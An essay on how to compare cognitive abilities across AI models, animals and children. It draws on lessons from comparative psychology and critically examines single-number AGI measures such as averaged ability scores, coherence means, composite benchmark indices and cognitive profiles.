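Psychologists who study animals and infants have long dealt with impressive scores that turned out to reflect something other than the ability being tested. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow their methods. In an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she argues that science still lacks adequate ways to measure machine cognition and proposes six principles for improving them.

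Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* advises researchers to beware of seeing human qualities in non-humans, design experiments to rule out other explanations, vary their tasks and be curious about how a system gets its answers. It also advises them to distinguish performance from competence and to study failures, including failures to confirm their own ideas.

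Her main example of a misleading success is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered questions in arithmetic and other subjects by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation found no trickery. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans was watching the questioner for tiny, unintended movements and stopped tapping when he saw them.

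The equivalent check for a model that answers questions about pictures is to remove the pictures. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models scored up to 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, without seeing the images. Part of a model's normal score on that test therefore may not depend on vision.

Ten years before the Hans investigation, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed what became known as Morgan's canon, the rule that researchers should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony hit on the trick by accident and gradually got better at it, but a visitor who saw only the result might have thought he understood latches.

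Morgan's canon is harder to apply to AI because "lower" assumes a scale based on animals. Memorisation would be a far-fetched explanation for a chimpanzee answering a thousand different questions correctly, but it is one of the first explanations to check for a model trained on much of the internet. The simpler explanation isn't always true, so researchers have to test it like any other.

Developmental psychologists hold children to the same standard. In 2007 a team reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill over one that pushed it down. Critics noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only when it had received help. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, babies preferred the puppet that had pushed it. The original team's leader responded with new experiments, but in 2024 a repeat of the study in 37 laboratories found no significant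 preference for the helper. Mitchell regrets that AI research has so few exchanges of this kind.

### Performance and competence

Competence is what a mind is able to do, and performance is what it does on a particular test. Because babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, Piaget thought they did not know that hidden objects still exist. But searching also takes memory and coordinated movements. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman avoided the need for searching by measuring how long babies looked. Five-month-olds stared longer when a screen seemed to swing through the space where a box stood hidden, as if they expected the box to stop it.

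Language models can fail for similarly irrelevant reasons. In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing small models on grammar. They either asked the model which of two sentences was grammatical or checked which sentence it assigned a higher probability. Models did better on the second test, which doesn't require them to understand a question.

Some of the poor results on pictures may have similar causes. Tan and colleagues reduced the images to 512 by 512 pixels and limited the commercial models to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. A model that needs a long chain of reasoning to work out how a shape looks when rotated might have reached the limit before finishing. Repeating the rotation task without the limit would show whether it lowered the scores.

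Attributing a failure to performance, though, requires separate evidence that the subject has the underlying competence, such as success when the experimenter removes one specific demand. There was such evidence for both the babies and the small models.

### Changing the surface and studying the errors

Someone who understands a problem should still be able to solve it when irrelevant details change. In one kind of analogy puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver must change *pqrs* in the same way. In a 2023 study, GPT-3 matched or beat people at such puzzles. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then rewrote them with the alphabet in a different order, or with symbols instead of letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse.

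Children can cope with such changes too. The University of Amsterdam's *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025) describes a study by Claire Stevenson, Mitchell and others in which children transferred their skill at letter puzzles to Greek letters and unfamiliar symbols, while the language models did not. Those models are out of date, and a newer one could have been trained on thousands of invented alphabets, so researchers have to keep inventing new variations.

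Asking test-takers to explain their answers can reveal differences between those with equal scores. In 2025 Mitchell's group gave people and three reasoning models simplified versions of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and asked them to state the rule for each one. The models received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. When people produced the right grid, they also gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Some of the models' other rules fit the examples but relied on, for instance, the numerical values of the colour codes.

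When the models had to work from images, their scores instead understated how often they found the intended rule. The models sometimes stated the rule correctly but drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged its size.

Wrong answers are also informative. In *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues found that young children and language models sometimes fell back on the same simple strategy of copying part of the puzzle. Tan and colleagues found that in mathematics and sentence understanding, the smallest models made errors like those of less able children, while larger models' errors were closer to those of more able children. They found no such progression in vocabulary.

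### Standards that people fail

The opposite danger is to demand more of an animal or a machine than people can manage. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, meaning an exaggerated picture of human abilities. In 2002 a crow named Betty became famous for bending a piece of wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Voudouris and colleagues note that children don't reliably think of doing this until they are between 8 and 10 years old, which is later than most people might expect.

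The trap-tube experiment shows why researchers need both warnings. Food lies in a clear horizontal tube with a hole in the floor on one side, and the animal has to push the food out with a stick without losing it down the hole. In 1994 Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli reported that one of four capuchin monkeys had learnt to do this. To check whether she understood the hole, they turned the tube over so that the hole was on top and food could not fall into it, but she still avoided it. By Morgan's canon, she had probably learnt a rule about which end to push from rather than how the hole worked.

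However, human adults also tend to avoid the harmless hole, although they know that food doesn't fall upwards. Avoiding it does no harm, so a person who understands the tube has no reason to change a habit that works. The monkey's failure is therefore poor evidence that she didn't understand the tube. Her success with the original tube is also poor evidence of understanding, because she could have solved it by following a simple rule.

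A better test makes the simple rule fail. Amanda Seed and colleagues ran such a test in 2006, giving rooks tubes with two different traps, only one of which would catch the food. Most of the birds learnt the first version, but only one also passed the later versions, where familiar visual cues no longer helped. AI agents and people should take the same sequence of tests, because we can't tell what a failure means without the people's results.

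Testing people can also show that a task is too hard to be informative. At least six children solved each task in Animal-AI, so none was impossible. But most children failed most of the tool-use tasks, so an agent's failure on those tasks doesn't show that it lacks an ability every child has.

### When equal scores mean equal ability

Like the Woodcock–Johnson tests, LEVANTE places children and questions on one scale, which works only if the questions keep the same order of difficulty for everyone. Apart from an allowance for guessing, it uses this formula for most of its tasks:

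*P* = 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

*P* is the chance of a correct answer, *θ* is the child's ability and *δ* is the question's difficulty. A child whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly. A model belongs on this scale only if the relative difficulty of the questions is the same for models as for children.

Tan and colleagues found only a weak match between the questions that were hard for children and those that were hard for models. Children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. Flat shapes were easier to rotate than solid ones for children, but harder for models.

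Suppose a child answers 90% of addition questions and 30% of fraction questions correctly, and a model answers 70% and 50%. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. If three-quarters of the questions are addition, the child scores 75% and the model 65%. If three-quarters are fractions, the child scores 45% and the model 55%. Their equal scores came from the mixture of questions, so it would be wrong to call the model "as good at mathematics as this child".

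Equal scores support a claim of equal ability if they stay equal when researchers change the mix of tasks, vary irrelevant details and block likely shortcuts. The test must also not be so easy or so hard that everyone scores the same, and neither side should lose marks because of the controls or picture quality. Even then, the scores support only the claim that both can do equally difficult tasks. A claim that they do them in the same way would also require similar errors and some evidence of how each reaches its answers.

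Hardly any comparison between animals, children and machines has met all these conditions. The children and the agents in Animal-AI scored about the same at fetching food in an open arena, but no longer did when the walls changed colour, even though this had seemed the safest claim of equality in the experiment.

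## Whether one number can represent general intelligence

A child and an AI model can get the same total on a mathematics test even though one is better at addition and the other at fractions. Adding more questions of either kind would then put one of them ahead. A single score for general intelligence has the same problem, because someone has to decide which abilities to include and how much each one counts.

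### Order, units and weights

A scale that measures how far apart two minds are must rank them and have equal units. If it combines several abilities, it also needs weights, which should have a better justification than someone's preference.

Suppose that agent A scores 9 for reasoning and 3 for memory, agent B scores 3 for reasoning and 9 for memory, and agent C scores 9 for both. Their weighted totals are:

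| Weight on reasoning | Weight on memory | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 7.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 25% | 75% | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9 |

A scores higher than B if reasoning has more than half the weight, and lower if it has less. C scores higher than both under any positive weights, because it is at least as good as each of them at everything and better at one thing. Decision theorists say that C dominates A and B.

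The overall ranking can also depend on the units. An agent D that scores 6 for both abilities ties with A at equal weights. If a test maker squares every score before adding, A gets 90 and D gets 72. With square roots instead, A gets 4.7 and D gets 4.9. C still beats all the others in both cases. Neither change affects who is better at reasoning or at memory, so knowing the order in each ability is not enough to rank A and D overall.

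Dominance becomes rarer as the number of abilities grows, unless the abilities correlate. The table assumes ten abilities whose scores follow a bell curve. The last column compares the total for five of the abilities with the total for the other five.

| Correlation between abilities | Chance that one of two agents dominates the other | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
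| 0.4 (typical of human tests) | 12% | 0.77 |
| 0.8 (typical of AI benchmarks) | 46% | 0.95 |

Because of the positive manifold, different weights give similar rankings, so a total is much less arbitrary among people and even less arbitrary among language models. But this doesn't help us rank the chimpanzee, the four-year-old girl and the language model, which belong to different populations. Each does better than each of the others on some tests, so their order depends on how the tests are weighted.

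Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single total for general intelligence is arbitrary. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula that is about as plausible will give a very different number. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, even within one subject. If so, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ test score would show whether a system has general intelligence.

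Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is convincing for agents with different strengths, but it doesn't apply when one agent dominates another. They accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, so some comparisons don't depend on the formula.

### An average of ten abilities

The simplest way to combine several abilities into one number is to average them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. With the help of Kevin McGrew, who had put together the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from that model and weighted each at 10% to give priority to breadth. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

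| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
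| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These results no longer describe current AI, but they still show how the average works. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it would have the higher average under any positive weights. But its total of 57% depends on the weights. It would be 52% if storing long-term memories counted twice, and 64% if reading and mathematics both did. Because GPT-5 scored zero on one ability and full marks on two, some set of weights would produce almost any total.

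A point for quick reactions adds as much to the total as a point for reasoning, but nobody has shown that the two represent equal amounts of intelligence or are equally hard to achieve. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it was more than halfway to AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues intended the scale for comparing AI with educated adults. It leaves out touch and movement, and a chimpanzee would score almost nothing for reading, writing or mathematics, so its low total would mainly reflect how it differs from an educated adult.

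### Penalties for weak abilities

An average allows a strength to make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory should not count as more than half general, however good its mathematics is. Fourati replaces the average with a family of averages:

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *s*ₙ*ᵖ*)/*n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores for the *n* abilities, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which weak abilities pull down even further.

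For agent A, which scores 9 and 3 on the two abilities, the results at *p* = 1, 0 and −1 are 6, 5.2 and 4.5. An agent that scores 5 on both gets 5 every time. It ranks below A when *p* is 1 or 0 and above A when *p* is −1, so changing *p* can reverse a ranking, as changing the weights can.

Fourati applied the formula to the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, starting from a total of 58% for GPT-5 rather than 57%:

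| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| *p* = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The last row is the proposed measure of coherence, which depends on a technical choice unrelated to intelligence. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing zeros with 1% of full marks would give about 39%.

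Fourati also imagined a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scored 30% for storing long-term memories. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Such a large jump makes sense for tasks where poor memory limits everything else the model does. A model could hardly manage a year-long project without remembering last week, but it can translate a contract that way, so no single value of *p* can be right for both tasks.

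The choice of tests also has a large effect. Fourati applied the same method to 17 AI benchmarks and got 67% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Much of the difference from GPT-5's 24% arises because these benchmarks didn't test long-term memory storage. GPT-5.1's ordinary average on them was 58.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 56.5%, but its harmonic mean was lower, at 10.8% compared with Claude's 16.8%. Most of the drop for both models came from a set of very hard contest problems, of which GPT-5.1 solved 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. The formula penalizes a low score in the same way whether the model lacks an ability or the test is simply very hard.

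Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, between 10% and 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a model's score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. Fourati accepts that no single number fully captures general intelligence and recommends looking at how the result changes with *p*.

### Composite indices

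Companies and researchers also publish total scores to help people choose between current models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

The nine tests use different units. The largest test of knowledge work gives each model an Elo rating, a score calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. A rating 200 points higher adds 1.5 points to the index, as does solving an extra 15% of the tasks in one of the coding tests. The company chose the conversion that makes these improvements count equally, and it could reasonably have chosen another.

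Models with the same overall score can have very different abilities. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same overall score, but it would be better for laboratory work and worse for office work.

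A model can also rank high despite a serious fault. One of the nine tests, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 factual questions and measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it can't answer correctly. Suppose that one model guesses on 60% of those questions and another on 10%. Guessing has 5% of the weight in the index, so the difference would change their scores by only 2.5 points, though a hospital might reasonably give it more weight.

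The index also changes over time. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis added two tests and removed a science test that had become too easy. It also doubled the weight of private test material, to 40%, to make it harder for companies to train for the tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first under the new version, and GPT-6 Astra was second, 4 points above the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later, Artificial Analysis reported that Fable and Astra were level and that Astra was 6 points above Sol. Replacing easy tests keeps the index useful for choosing a model, but it makes scores from different versions hard to compare, and a lead of a point or two means little.

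Epoch AI's Capabilities Index fits a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, much as the Woodcock–Johnson tests do with people and questions. This avoids hand-picked weights, but the result still depends on the choice of benchmarks.

Some people combine the indices into a further total. *LLM Benchmark Results*, by Vyas, includes Epoch AI's index in one such total with a weight of up to 30%, which shrinks when a model's score is uncertain. The weight can therefore differ between models, so a model can rank above another that beats it on every test. Suppose that all scores are on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other tests take up the remaining weight. A model that scores 90 on Epoch AI's index and 50 on everything else gets a total of 56 if the index has a weight of 15%. A model that scores 85 and 48 gets 58 if the index has a weight of 27%.

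### Capability and generality

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single number with separate measures of an agent's capability and generality. Generality is how evenly the agent succeeds on tasks up to a given difficulty.

In the team's example, two agents each take six tasks and average 0.625. The first scores between 0.5 and 0.75 on every task, while the second does very well on four and fails two completely. By the team's definition, the second agent is more general, even though its scores vary much more, with a variance of 0.203 compared with 0.016. This is because it fails only at the hard tasks, while the first agent gets every question in one subject wrong, including the easy ones, and so makes mistakes at every level of difficulty.

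The calculation uses *ψ*(*h*), the proportion of tasks of difficulty *h* that the agent gets right:

- Capability is Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*, the area under the curve of success against difficulty.
- The moment is *M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*, which counts success on harder tasks more heavily.
- Spread is *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), which is zero if the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it.
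- Generality is Γ = 1/*S*.

The team also rescales generality to run from −1 to 1. Here are three imaginary agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 6 and nothing harder | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves 60% of tasks at every difficulty | 6 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Solves everything above 4 and nothing easier | 6 | 6.9 | −1 |

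If two agents have perfect generality, the more capable one can solve everything the other can, so a single number, their capability, is enough to rank them. The further agents are from perfect generality, the more a single number leaves out.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to existing data on people, animals and AI systems:

| Task | Subjects | Average generality | Correlation between generality and capability |
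|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Continuing a series of letters | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted objects | People, macaques and neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical problems | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Humans, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |
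| Video games | 23 AI systems and a human | 0.83 | −0.17 |

The results on letter series show that high capability does not guarantee high generality. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps in the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They could continue some difficult series but failed on easy ones with a different kind of pattern. On images of distorted objects, people had both the highest capability and the highest generality. Humans and macaques always got more than 60% of the easiest images right, but none of the six neural networks did.

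On another test, however, simple learning programs had about the same capability as people and higher generality. The rats' results were the least orderly. Their accuracy hardly depended on how many smells they had to remember, although researchers usually assume that a rat can remember a certain number and no more.

The generality scores in different rows aren't comparable. For the last three rows, the team had no independent measure of difficulty, so it set thresholds based on subjects' scores. An animal that passes a high threshold has automatically passed all the lower ones, which makes its generality look high. The orangutans' 0.74 therefore doesn't show that they are more general than the people who did the mazes.

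Even when difficulty is measured independently, there can be more than one way to measure it. The team ranked 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. A neural network had the highest capability when difficulty depended on how much a flower resembled flowers of other species, but a simple linear method did when difficulty depended on how many questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower. Comparing different kinds of mind is harder still, because different questions are hard for children and for AI models. The two numbers give more information than one, but the choice of difficulty scale affects them, somewhat as the choice of weights affects a total.

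A low generality score can have different causes. An agent that gets 60% of tasks right at every difficulty might know nothing about some subjects, or it might be careless.

### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind has proposed leaving out the total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem-solving and social cognition, combine several of the rest. Shane Legg, who helped devise the universal intelligence formula, is a co-author.

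Under the proposal, researchers first test a system on many private tasks for each of ten faculties. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of these adults the system beats on each faculty. These ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

The profile still allows some overall conclusions. A system above the human median on all ten faculties has no major weakness compared with people, however the faculties are weighted. This is a much higher standard than matching a typical person, because few people are above the median at everything. If each pair of faculties correlated at 0.4, only about 6% of people would meet it.

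However, each percentage also combines several abilities. Memory, for example, includes knowing facts, recalling events and remembering to do something later, and researchers must decide how to combine them. Psychology doesn't settle which faculties to list either. Hendrycks and colleagues also list ten, but theirs include speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and the network. The DeepMind list includes attention and metacognition, but the list from Hendrycks and colleagues does not.

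No real system has such a profile yet. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the idea with hypothetical examples, and say that good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are still lacking. They add that results will depend on which tools a system is allowed to use. For example, a history quiz doesn't test the memory of a system that can search the internet.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity

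All these methods assume that each ability is a quantity. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists are not justified in assuming this. He says researchers should test whether an attribute is a quantity before they try to measure it, but that most of them instead assigned numbers by some rule and called the result measurement.

IQ test makers convert ranks into points by assuming that ability follows a bell curve, so the steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal only by convention. Nobody has shown that they represent equal differences in ability.

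Michell objects that psychologists have seldom checked whether abilities are quantities, not that measuring them is impossible. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey described a way to make such checks for things that nobody can lay end to end like rods. Suppose that Ann does as well on medium questions as Ben does on hard ones, and Ben does as well on easy questions as Carl does on medium ones. If success depends on the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty, and both are quantities, Ann must do as well on easy questions as Carl does on hard ones. If she doesn't, the numbers can't have the equal units the theory requires. Models like the one behind the Woodcock–Johnson scale assume this kind of trade-off between ability and difficulty, and psychologists disagree about whether a good fit to the data is enough evidence for it.

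The philosopher Tim Crane rejects the scale for a different reason. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview by Arnold (2026), he says that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. People can think intelligently or unintelligently, just as they can act well or badly, and what counts as intelligent depends on the context. Someone who is poor at logic may be very good at understanding other people. Crane concludes that intelligence has no hidden nature for science to discover, and that no single scale could run from a bacterium to a leading philosopher.

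Crane is probably right that no discovery about the brain will show how much tact is worth compared with algebra. But an evaluative concept can have measurable parts, just as "good driver" is evaluative and yet we can count a driver's accidents. Crane also accepts that there are real questions about people's cognitive capacities, and researchers can study those without settling what should be called intelligence.

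The idea of superintelligence doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, although Crane says it does and concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine could meet that definition by beating people in each domain separately, so no total score is needed.

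### Prediction and the football quotient

Defenders of a general measure can accept much of this and still find a rough total useful. The blogger Scott Alexander argued this way in 2023, comparing intelligence to strength. People's scores on the math and verbal parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate at about 0.72. Alexander considers a concept that captures such a pattern coherent enough to use, including for AI.

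One critic replied by imagining a football quotient, calculated from skills such as dribbling and shooting. It would describe goalkeepers poorly, and two players with the same quotient could have different strengths, but it would account for much of the difference between players and might help predict who would be good at basketball. The critic thought IQ was useful in the same way. But GPT-4 would do very well in a written football exam and could not take the physical part, while a trained monkey would do well in the physical part and could not take the written one. People who are good at one skill tend to be good at others partly because nearly everyone has eyes, a long-term memory and a working body. AI systems can lack any of these, so the critic saw less reason to expect one general measure to work for them.

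Another reader answered that computing power might serve as the general factor in AI, since it had driven most of the progress. The reader also thought arguments about AI rapidly improving itself would still hold if intelligence were a collection of separate abilities. Since then, scores on different benchmarks have correlated strongly, which suggests that the critic was too pessimistic about language models, though it doesn't show whether computing power is the reason. The comparison with the monkey is harder to answer because the two kinds of agent share hardly any skills.

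A number has to meet fewer conditions to predict something than to measure it. An employer choosing between two applicants needs a score that ranks the better one higher more often than chance. Ability tests can do this even if intelligence is not a quantity in Michell's sense, so his objection affects claims such as "twice as intelligent" much more than it affects hiring.

However, predicting performance from a score requires evidence from similar cases. Employers can rely on a test because researchers have compared thousands of workers' scores with their job performance. The football quotient might predict skill at basketball because people use the same legs and lungs in both games. Nobody has a comparable sample of apes, children and language models that have all taken one test and then attempted the same work.
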